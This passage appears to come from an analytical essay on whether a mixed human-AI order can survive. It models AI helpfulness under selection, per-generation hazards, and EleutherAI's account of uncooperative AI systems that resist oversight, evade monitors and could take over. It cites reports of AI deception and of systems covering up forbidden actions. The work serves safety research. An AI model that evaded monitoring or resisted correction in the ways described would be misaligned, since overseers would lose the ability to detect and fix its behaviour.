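Erosion is slower if people still favour helpful systems to some extent. In three simulations of this kind, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, but it was falling towards 48%, 38% and 20%. It took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels. In the last case, people needed a helpful share of one third to avoid harm, so the order looked very safe for a generation even though it would eventually harm them.

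People can be safe without keeping control forever. If they direct their help well enough before giving up control, selection may keep systems helpful afterwards. If they start directing it only later, helpful systems have to recover from whatever share they have left.

### What the model leaves out

The equation for human growth contains no wars or pandemics, which is largely why the danger ends once people pass the threshold. If people have one and a half times the repair capacity they need and a pandemic halves it, they fall back below the threshold, and the race restarts with far more AI systems in the world.

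As in the random walk, people have a chance of never falling back only if their capacity can grow without limit or such disasters become ever less likely.

A shock that disables AI systems would also hurt people who rely on them for food, electricity and medical care. Lo and Zhao give a separate example in which people who can manage without AI have 30% fewer children in normal times, but are the only people who have children in a human generation when AI fails. With 50 AI generations in each human generation, selection favours a fully independent population if AI fails in 1% of AI generations, but one in which only about 32% of people are independent if it fails in 0.2%. In this example, at least 40% must be independent for people to have enough power over AI systems that the systems benefit from being helpful.

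Frequent small failures may therefore protect a mixed order by keeping people able to cope. This resembles what Riris and colleagues found in ancient populations. Conversely, very reliable AI could lead to a loss of control like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people would stop maintaining skills they rarely needed. Regular drills might maintain those skills without real failures.

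The model also measures human success by numbers and largely leaves out power. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they do not derive AI's effects on people from how an economy works. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* models the relationship with terms for trust, governance and conflict. In that model too, mutual benefit has the strongest influence on whether the two sides coexist, while inequality between them is the main cause of conflict.

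AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model don't plan ahead. Real ones might help people only while they needed repairs, or try to influence the institutions that judge them. They might also act together, whereas the insurance argument depends on some copies helping while others don't. If every copy in a lineage has to act alike, selection favours either full helpfulness or none. With shocks in 5% of generations, a 10% cost of helping and perfect accuracy, selection then favours full helpfulness only if AI systems have less than about 16% of people's capacity to recover. If copies act independently, some helpfulness survives until that figure reaches 53%.

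Nobody knows the real values of the model's parameters, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI systems couldn't repair themselves and that people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of the combinations. With rewards of 20%, this rose to 36%. It was 99.7% when they combined more frequent shocks, less burdensome helping, more accurate people and a lower required share.

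These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that people will survive. A combination that fails the test does not imply that people are eliminated, because AI systems that can't repair themselves can't drive the human population to zero in the model. But the low starting figure suggests that selection favours enough help only if several conditions hold at once.

### What would show which case applies

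The most important thing to measure is how well AI systems could recover without people. Cotra suggests that a large AI population that is not yet fully self-sufficient might need only thousands of people, while Lee thinks it would need far more, because mines, cables and power lines all over the world need workers on site. Researchers could track how many people are needed, how long robots work between repairs, and how many steps of chip production still need an experienced worker. Lee points out that much of what these workers know is not in any textbook.

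A large fall in the number of people AI systems depend on would be a warning even if the number stayed well above zero, because AI systems that needed 10,000 people could look after those people and let everyone else die. For a mixed order, it also matters whether the people AI depends on can refuse to work, and whether they would do so to protect everyone else.

The next question is whether each system receives less human help as AI grows. After a large failure, investigators could record how much of the recovery came from a single repair that reached every system, and how much needed labour or equipment for each one. If the labour and equipment needed for recovery rose in proportion to the number of systems, the version that ends in certain elimination would be closer to the truth. They could also record which systems people restored first. If companies brought back the most profitable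 systems whether or not they had served people well, AI lineages would gain little protection from being helpful.

The frequency of shared failures is harder to measure. Lo and Zhao know of no record of events that match the shocks in their model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends testing whole populations of AI models for shared failures, much as financial regulators look for risks that many banks share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adds that counting companies or model families is a poor guide to shared failures, so such tests should compare how the models behave. The tests could show how likely AI systems are to fail together, but not whether the systems would need people to restore them.

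## Whether the risk falls with each generation of AI

Even without a war or a power failure, a mixed order takes a risk whenever it replaces its AI systems, because the new ones may not behave as their builders intended. Some people think this risk arises only once, when AI first becomes powerful. If so, an order that survives it may be permanently safe from AI. Others think the risk returns every time an AI system builds its successor. In that case, the order can last only if the risk falls fast enough from one generation to the next for the total hazard to be finite.

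### A danger that comes once or keeps returning

In an online debate, one participant argued that the risk is a one-off. A powerful AI system might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, people will probably go on to live long and healthy lives. The system's motives don't change at random every day, and it has a reason to preserve them, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal.

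Another participant replied that the risk could return in several ways. An AI system that upgrades itself or designs a more advanced system can make mistakes, just as people can, although its mistakes might be less obvious. A system that behaves well almost all the time might meet a situation so unfamiliar that it permanently loses its good motives. Because AI systems choose their actions partly at random, there may always be a tiny chance that one chooses a disastrous plan.

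The one-off view is most plausible if a single system becomes powerful enough to wait until it knows how to build a successor safely before doing so. In a mixed order, a system that waited might lose ground to its rivals. A system might also fail to pass on its motives even if it wants to. If every generation carries the same small risk of a mistake, the original motives will eventually be lost.

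A one-off risk can look like a recurring one if flaws take years to appear. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and a flawed system has a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe never exceeds 10%, but about half of it comes after the first 13 years.

### Failures per task and failures per generation

Whether a mixed order survives depends on the hazard in each generation, not on the failure rate per task that developers often measure. Suppose one generation of AI systems carries out a million tasks, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of a mistake that permanently ends human power. The hazard for that generation is about 1%. If the next generation is half as likely to make such a mistake on each task but carries out twice as many tasks, its hazard is also about 1%. If this pattern continues indefinitely, absorption is certain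 even though AI becomes more reliable per task in every generation.

If the failure rate instead falls fourfold each time the number of tasks doubles, the hazard halves with each generation. Starting from 1%, the hazards of all generations add up to 2%, so the order has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

In general, if the number of tasks grows by a factor a and the failure rate falls by a factor b, each generation's hazard is a/b times the one before, so the total hazard is finite if b is greater than a. A small margin can be enough. If tasks double and the failure rate falls by a factor of 2.2, a first hazard of 1% adds up to a total of 11%, which gives about a 90% chance of permanent survival. If the failure rate falls by a factor of only 1.9, half of such orders fail within 30 generations, or less than eight years if a generation lasts three months.

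People could limit the hazard by keeping AI systems away from the most dangerous tasks, so that the number of dangerous tasks they do grows more slowly than the total. The hazard also depends on the ability to recover from failures. If AI systems fail half as often but each failure is twice as likely to be permanent, the hazard per task doesn't change.

### How long an AI agent works before it fails

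In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord analysed data on AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves. The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks such as programming and records how long each task takes a person. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Ord found that the data roughly fit a constant hazard per minute of human working time.

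Each agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The pattern predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that it reached that rate on 15-minute tasks.

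Ord suggests that a long task contains many steps, that an agent has to get all of them right, and that current agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. They may be better at correcting mistakes, or the figures may combine people of different abilities. Ord did not run a formal statistical test, and he warns that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of task.

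If the hazard per minute halves, an agent can do tasks twice as long with the same chance of success. If people then give it tasks twice as long, it will fail just as often per task. The total number of failures depends on how quickly agents improve compared with how quickly their workload grows.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling times by less than 10%, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

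EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimates that the AI labour used to build AI doubles every three to seven months, with a central estimate of five. If Ord's pattern holds and failures depend on the total amount of work, we can combine that pattern with EleutherAI's estimate. The table shows how the number of failures changes each time AI labour doubles.

| Task length doubles every | Labour doubles every 3 months | Labour doubles every 5 months | Labour doubles every 7 months |
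|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 45% more | 17% more | 6% fewer |
| 131 days | 24% more | 11% fewer | 35% fewer |
| 89 days | 2% fewer | 39% fewer | 62% fewer |

Agents become steadily more reliable in every case, but in three of the nine the number of failures grows.

Results on real work may be less encouraging than results on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

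Most of these failures are harmless, because an agent that can't finish a program doesn't threaten human power. A system that skilfully pursues something people don't want is more dangerous, and greater skill doesn't reduce that danger.

### AI systems that build AI systems

In August 2026, EleutherAI published a model of whether AI systems will remain cooperative as they take over the work of building their successors. It divides AI labour into cooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that resist oversight and pass this tendency on. EleutherAI counts behaviour task by task, so a single system can contribute to both.

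Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident. For example, an AI system might overlook a flaw in the training data that teaches its successor to hide mistakes. EleutherAI calls this leakage and assumes that uncooperative labour doesn't produce cooperative labour in the same way, because carelessness is unlikely to make a system more cooperative.

People and cooperative AI systems try to detect uncooperative behaviour and fix its causes, while uncooperative systems look for ways to avoid detection. Detection also gets harder as AI systems become larger and more complex, even if none of them is trying to hide.

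Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, k the leakage rate, and z the fraction of new uncooperative labour that repairs intercept. Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, the amount of new uncooperative labour for each unit of AI labour is

(1 − z) × (k × (1 − q) + q).

The first term in the second bracket is leakage from cooperative labour, and the second is uncooperative labour reproducing itself. The share q moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour.

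EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative today. It puts leakage at 6.2% and assumes that people and cooperative systems detect half of all uncooperative behaviour. They have fixed slightly more than half of what they detect, so z is about 28%. With these values, the uncooperative share eventually rises to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, although it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

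We can check the 25% with arithmetic. By then, evasion has reduced z to about 19%. Out of 100 units of AI labour, the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves and the 75 cooperative units leak about 4.7 more. Repairs intercept 19% of these 29.7 uncooperative units, which leaves 24. Some repairs discard work instead of correcting it, so total output is about 96 units, of which the 24 uncooperative units make up 25%.

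The share of uncooperative labour is roughly stable today because people still do about five times as much of this work as AI systems do. Existing uncooperative labour therefore has little influence on new systems, and nearly all new uncooperative labour comes from leakage. As AI systems do more of the work, existing uncooperative labour can lead to more uncooperative labour in new systems. Leakage alone would keep the share near 5%.

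In this model, the risk from AI recurs. Even if every AI system were perfectly cooperative today, leakage would begin again tomorrow and the uncooperative share would still end up near 25%.

### What keeps the share low and what leads to takeover

EleutherAI finds that any one of these changes would be enough to bring the share below 10% in the long run:

- Leakage is about half the central estimate.
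- Uncooperative labour reproduces itself about 30% less effectively than cooperative labour.
- People put three times as much effort into monitoring, or monitoring turns out to be about three times as productive.
- People fix known problems about six times as fast.

Even almost instant repairs would leave the share at about 8%, because people can't fix a problem they haven't found. EleutherAI's rough conclusion is that spending on safety should triple.

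The central estimate may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes all misbehaviour can spread to later systems. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* notes that uncooperative systems can't yet survive without human help. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could spread, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%.

In the equations, a small increase in the leakage rate, from 6.2% to 8.5%, leads to takeover, with uncooperative labour eventually replacing cooperative labour completely. As the uncooperative share grows, fewer systems look for problems and more try to hide them, so repairs intercept less and less. Much slower repairs, or an advantage for uncooperative systems in reproducing themselves, could have the same effect. Hendrycks expects such an advantage, but EleutherAI assumes none in its central estimate.

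EleutherAI warns that the model is unreliable once the uncooperative share is large. The model leaves out open conflict between the two kinds of system and assumes that people don't respond to bad news by moving resources to safety. A takeover in the model shows that the share would leave the safe range, but the model doesn't reliably predict what would happen afterwards.

Keeping the share below 10% would not be enough to make a mixed order last forever. If the hazard depends on the share and the share settles at 8%, the hazard also settles at a constant level, and absorption is certain.

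The hazard might instead depend on the total amount of uncooperative labour, which can grow even while the share shrinks. Suppose leakage stopped completely and repairs kept intercepting 28% of new uncooperative labour. With EleutherAI's other central values, the share would fall by about 29% each time AI labour doubled, but the total would rise by about 42%. The total would shrink only if repairs intercepted more than 57% of new uncooperative labour.

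The share of AI systems that are uncooperative matters more than their total number if cooperative systems can block them, because defence then grows along with the threat. The total matters more for harm that a few systems could do before anyone could respond, such as releasing an engineered virus.

### No single moment of handover

After about a year on the central path, AI systems do as much of the work of building AI as people do. Nothing special happens then. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI systems do ten times as much as people, and takes several more years to pass 20%. The share rises faster in many of the simulated worlds with other parameter values. Among those that end above 20%, a quarter pass that level within five months of AI matching human labour.

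People therefore can't make the order safe by checking AI systems very carefully just before handing over control. In EleutherAI's model the handover lasts for years, and people and cooperative AI systems have to keep finding and repairing problems throughout.

The change is gradual partly because EleutherAI holds leakage constant. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, cooperation breaks down suddenly with one new system. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 90%. Auditors should be able to see such a jump, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. But responding to it would be very hard, because monitoring and repair would both have to become 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10%.

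### Uncertain values and random shocks

Many of the model's values are educated guesses, so EleutherAI also ran it with hundreds of combinations drawn at random from plausible ranges. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of these runs. If 35% were the chance of getting through one generation safely, the chance of getting through five would be about 0.5%.

But each simulated world keeps the same values, including its level of leakage, for all 317 doublings of AI labour, or about 130 years at one doubling every five months. The 35% reflects uncertainty about which kind of world we live in, and it would change if EleutherAI chose different ranges.

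An appendix lets leakage and reproduction vary randomly over time, which lowers the proportion of worlds that stay below 10% from 35% to between 20% and 29%. Large variations lower it more than small ones, especially if extreme changes are common. Good spells don't make up for bad ones, because a bad spell can lead to a permanent loss of control and a good one does little for long-term safety. The model still doesn't give a hazard rate, because it leaves out the events that would end human control.

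Constant leakage works much like a hazard floor because it creates new uncooperative labour in every generation. Leakage might rise as AI systems pursue broader goals, because broader goals are more likely to conflict with the rules people want them to follow. It might fall if people and AI systems learn to train successors more reliably.

### Evidence on the trend

Some rates of misbehaviour are falling. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8% of cases for its model o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2. On EleutherAI's most favourable reading of these figures, the rate falls by about 20% each time AI labour doubles. The total amount of deception would still grow by about 60% per doubling, since the rate would have to halve to keep the total constant. Audits of Anthropic's models suggest that misbehaviour as a whole has hardly become less common.

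In five of Anthropic's reports on its models, scores for misbehaviour on a fixed audit halved about every four months. EleutherAI thinks AI labour doubles slightly more slowly than that, so known problems are disappearing faster than AI labour is growing. But the next generation may have problems that the audit doesn't cover.

AI systems could speed up the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In EleutherAI's model, faster repairs help only with problems that somebody has already found.

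A lasting fall in risk requires training that also works in situations nobody has tested, because each generation of AI takes on new tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success with such training. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the scores, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits.

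By December, the evidence was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

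The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the right kind of training can carry over to new situations, while Lindsey described how training often turns out in practice. The May result gives a reason to think leakage could fall, but it doesn't show that leakage has fallen from one generation to the next.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that advanced AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. If this continues, EleutherAI's assumption that people can detect half of uncooperative behaviour may be too optimistic, even while such behaviour is still rare.

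Good behaviour in today's models does not prove that the risk falls with each generation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The 2026 evidence supports both judgements. People are getting better at fixing the problems they know about, but there is no good evidence that the hazard per task is falling fast enough to offset the growing number of tasks.

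### Auditing old and new models

A low rate of observed misbehaviour is only weak evidence of safety. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35% of worlds end well. That share is 60% among worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than it is today by the time AI labour matches human labour, and 29% among the rest. But every world that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly and looks almost the same to auditors throughout.

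Auditors could learn more by testing old models again with new tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which audits find misbehaviour for two imaginary models.

| | At release | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.5% | 4% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Newer model | 2% | 6% | 7.8% | 8% |

At release, the newer model seemed to behave better. In later audits, the measured rate of misbehaviour levels off at 5% for the older model and 8% for the newer one, which suggests that misbehaviour had become more common. It also seems to have become harder to detect, since the first audit found half of the older model's misbehaviour but only a quarter of the newer model's. If the newer model also did ten times as many tasks, it produced 16 times as many cases of misbehaviour.

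Running old audits on new models would instead measure how quickly developers fix known problems. If old audits find fewer problems in each generation while new audits find more, developers are fixing the known problems but new kinds are replacing them.

EleutherAI found that Anthropic's newer audits tend to give the same model a worse score than older ones did. This fits EleutherAI's prediction that better tools find more misbehaviour. The amount of misbehaviour found in these models has not yet levelled off, so nobody knows how much the audits still miss.

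When results level off, it might be because the tools have stopped improving. Auditors could check this by testing whether the tools still find new problems in newer models. They would also need to test each model on the kind of work it did when in use, since harder tasks could make an old model look worse than it was. Companies would have to keep the models, the audits and records of the work to make these tests possible.

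The main weakness of this method is that auditors may not understand one generation until it has already built the next. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood systems to build new AI, even when more capable ones are available. This would probably slow progress, but it would give auditors time to find a flaw in a system before that system builds its successor.

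## What a record of survival shows about the hazard

An order can last a long time without becoming any safer, and its survival can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. If a mixed order survived for two centuries, through several wars and hundreds of generations of AI, people living in it would probably conclude that it had become safer, and they might be right.

### Why a constant hazard can seem to fall

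Suppose there are 1,000 mixed orders on different planets. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 10% per century, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. These hazards never change. At first the average hazard is 5.5%. After ten centuries, about 174 fragile orders and 452 sturdy ones are left, so the average among the survivors is 3.5%. After fifty centuries, only two or three fragile orders are left, so the average is 1.1%, even though no individual order has become safer.

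The same arithmetic applies to a single order whose hazard nobody knows. If we start by thinking that hazards of 10% and 1% per century are equally likely, ten safe centuries should lower our estimate from 5.5% to 3.5%, even though the order is as dangerous as it was before.

This is one explanation of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer, such as books in print for centuries, to go on lasting longer. Nassim Taleb links the effect to things that grow stronger under stress. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it doesn't require this. A radioactive atom of an unknown type never changes until it decays, but the longer it has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue.

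Our estimate of the hazard can fall even while the true hazard rises. Suppose an order's hazard is proportional to its age, and we think all values of the constant of proportionality up to some maximum are equally likely. If the order survives for a long time t, our estimate of its hazard is about 2/t. Each time the order's age doubles, the true hazard doubles and our estimate halves, because surviving that long is strong evidence that the constant is small. Ord finds the same pattern for hazards that rise as any fixed power of time, but not for hazards that rise exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age.

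In a group of orders, the early loss of fragile members has an effect of an exact size. At any moment,

change in the average hazard = average change in the survivors' own hazards − variance of the survivors' hazards.

The variance measures how much the hazards differ from one another, and it is never negative. The average hazard can therefore fall simply because fragile members are lost. If it rises, the hazard of at least some members must be rising.

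### When every chance is equally likely at first

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this kind of learning in 1814. Let p be the chance of absorption in each period, and suppose that before we have any evidence, we think every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This starting belief is called a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance of lasting n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

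∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of lasting n + 1 periods is 1/(n + 2) by the same formula. An order that has lasted n periods therefore survives the next one with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so its risk in that period is 1/(n + 2).

After 98 safe years, the estimated risk for the next year is 1%, and the order has about an even chance of lasting another 98. But the estimated risks from the first year on are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the predicted chance of lasting n years from the start is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero.

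The result also depends on how we divide time. After 100 safe years, the formula gives a 50% chance of absorption in the next 100 if we count in years. If we count the same record as one safe century, the chance is 1/3.

### The gamma version

We can avoid this problem by working in continuous time. Let λ be the unknown hazard rate, and let the prior be a gamma distribution, in which the probability density of λ is proportional to

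λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ).

The average hazard rate under this prior is a/b. To account for t safe years, we multiply the density by the chance of surviving them, e^(−λt). The result is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, as Dorsch explains in *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper. The estimated hazard is then a/(b + t), so b works like a number of safe years already counted.

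Adding up the estimated hazard over the first t years gives a × log((b + t)/b), so the predicted chance of lasting t years is

(b/(b + t))^a.

If a is 1 and b is 100 years, the estimated hazard starts at 1% a year and falls to 0.5% after 100 safe years and 0.1% after 900. The order has a 10% chance of lasting 900 years, compared with about 0.01% if we knew the hazard was 1% a year. With the falling estimate, its chance of lasting a million years is about 0.01%, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. For any a and b, the estimate eventually falls like a/t, which is just too slow for the total hazard to be finite.

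### Why learning can't bound the total

The same limit applies to every prior. The predicted chance of lasting forever is an average over the paths the hazard might follow, weighted by how likely we thought each path was at the start. It is above zero only if the prior gives some weight to paths with a finite total hazard.

Suppose we give a 10% probability to Ord's earlier series, in which the hazard starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, and 90% to a constant 1% hazard. The chance of lasting forever is then 9%. It rises to 22% after 100 centuries of survival and 94% after 500, because an order with a constant 1% hazard would probably have failed by then. In a footnote, Ord calls this a more general Lindy effect, in which the chance of lasting forever grows with age.

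But if the alternative is a constant hazard of 0.01% per century, 500 safe centuries raise the chance of lasting forever only from 9.0% to 9.6%, because an order would probably survive that long either way. So waiting would do little to settle the dispute between Thorstad and his critics about which prior is reasonable.

### Predicting from age alone

Taleb has suggested that the Lindy effect can also arise when strength drifts up and down at random and failure comes when it drops below some minimum. This resembles the random walk in which gains and losses are equally likely. Old orders tend to be strong because the weak ones have already failed. Ord notes that the median remaining life in this model is three times the present age, so an order that had lasted 100 years would have an even chance of lasting another 300, though it would still be certain to fail eventually.

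The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how much longer a thing will last from its age alone. If we come across it at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted range.

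*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such ranges are too wide for a correct prediction to mean much. For the journal *Nature*, 123 years old in 1993, the range was about 3 to 4,800 years. The median prediction is that a thing will last as long again as it already has. Ord shows that, over a whole population, this is too high as often as it is too low, but it can be badly wrong in individual cases. For example, it would give a two-year-old child two more years and a 90-year-old another 90.

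### What 200,000 years of survival support

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk had been 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. The genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long at a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

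These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. They also apply to the average risk over the whole period, so they don't show whether the risk rose or fell.

Survivorship could bias such a calculation, since nobody would be here to make it if humans had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability can arise by chance at any time, a high-risk species that acquires it will usually have done so early, and will see only a short record of survival. A long record is therefore still evidence of low risk. In the simplest model, correcting for survivorship raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

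The record would be almost worthless as evidence about the hazard if species always took about 200,000 years to develop the ability to study their past, because every species with that ability would then see a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

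The limits on natural risk do not cover dangers that humans have created. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than 250 times the lowest of those limits.

A mixed order would start with no record. After 50 safe years, the method that puts natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year would exclude only hazards above about 4.6% a year. At that hazard, the order would have a 90% chance of lasting only about 2.3 more years, or one twenty-second of its age. The ratio is the same at any age, so supporting a 90% chance of lasting another million years would require a safe record about 22 million years long. Conditions would also have to stay the same, which is unlikely if new AI systems arrive every few months.

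### Three shapes for the same hazard

With so little direct evidence, forecasts depend heavily on the shape that people assume for the hazard. In a June 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the probability that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three models:

- a time of perils
- a Markov chain in which civilisation moves between phases and can end in several competing ways
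- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop

Sepulveda-Jimenez bases the natural risk on the limits from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. For the other rates, Sepulveda-Jimenez starts with a prior in which they tend to be high or low together, then updates it with forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

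The median probability of collapse ranges from about 1% in a "post-alignment" case to about 49% in a version of the causal model, equivalent to constant hazards of about 0.1% and 6.5% per century. The gap between models is wider than the uncertainty within any one of them, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes nearly all of this gap to the models' structure. Some of it also seems to come from different assumptions about AI, given the "post-alignment" label.

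The forecasts do little to narrow this range. They end in 2100, so they cover less than a tenth of the period. They also concern only extinction, while the models count collapses that leave survivors as well. One parameter links the two outcomes, but the forecasts barely changed its estimate from the prior. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

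### How states and democracies fail as they age

Human institutions provide better data, because many of them have already failed. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), this pattern appeared in two separate databases, one of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and the other of 291 societies.

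Survivorship can't explain the early rise, because the loss of fragile states would have lowered the average risk. At least some states must have become more vulnerable with age. The later plateau is harder to interpret, because individual states might have kept growing more vulnerable while the weakest dropped out.

In *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, astronithin describes an earlier study, Samuel Arbesman's 2011 analysis of 41 empires. Their lifespans fitted a constant hazard, with no effect of age. But if the empires differed in strength, the average hazard could have stayed constant even while each empire's own hazard rose with age.

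Some democracies seem to become safer. In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, Milan Svolik (2008) separated democracies that last because they are firmly established, or "consolidated", from those that have merely been lucky, and found that many existing democracies were consolidated. Whether a democracy consolidated depended on its economic development, its type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before it. Only recessions affected when unconsolidated democracies fell. Earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk to young democracies and overestimated the risk to old ones.

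Svolik looked for a point in a democracy's life at which its risk drops sharply and stays low (*Which Democracies Will Last?*, 2014). He found one in new democracies for military coups, but not for takeovers by leaders already in office. Suppose coups carry a 2% risk a year for twenty years and none afterwards, while takeovers by sitting leaders carry a constant 1%. The total annual risk falls from 3% to 1%, but the democracy is still certain to fall eventually.

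A mixed order might likewise become very good at stopping an open attack by AI systems and still be vulnerable to systems that already run the administration and gradually stop answering to people.

These studies mostly measure setbacks. Some of the "terminations" that Scheffer and colleagues counted were only changes of ruling elite, and a country that loses its democracy can regain it, so the rates can't be used to estimate absorption in a mixed order. The studies do show that age alone doesn't make institutions safe, and that one danger can fade while another persists. In a University of Exeter press release, Scheffer argued that the forces that destabilised past societies, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity, still matter today.

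### Telling a real fall from an apparent one

To find out whether things are really becoming less likely to fail, Ord suggests either inspecting each one closely or repeating an experiment many times on the same one.

Ord's earlier analysis suggested that an AI agent's hazard is roughly constant during a task. Gus Hamilton has since tested this with a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it falls over time if k is below 1. Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. The agents may have become more reliable as they worked, or they may have failed early on the hard tasks and kept going on the easy ones. Running the same agent many times on the same task would help to separate these explanations. Even if the hazard really does fall this way, the total hazard would still grow without limit, because it is proportional to t^k and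 k is above zero.

People could count the setbacks from which a mixed order recovers, even though they can't rerun the order. Suppose an order has 32 serious setbacks in its first decade and 16, 8, 4 and 2 in the next four decades, with no change in how people record them. The loss of fragile orders can't explain this fall, because all the setbacks happened to the same order. If different countries adopted a new safeguard at different times, and setbacks became rarer in each country soon after it did so, the safeguard would be a likely cause.

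The hazard depends on how often setbacks happen and how likely each one is to be permanent, and that likelihood might rise over time. Investigators could record how many safeguards failed in each setback and how long people took to regain control. Slower recovery can be a warning of collapse. In the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, recovery from each crisis was slower than from the one before, according to Resilience. An order could therefore be becoming more dangerous even as setbacks became rarer, if recovery was slowing.

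As an order becomes safer, there are fewer setbacks to study. If setbacks kept halving each decade after the fifth, there would be about two on average in the next three decades. If they levelled off at one per decade, there would be three on average. Nobody could reliably tell from the count which case was true. But if each setback has the same chance of becoming permanent, the order can last forever only if the halving continues.
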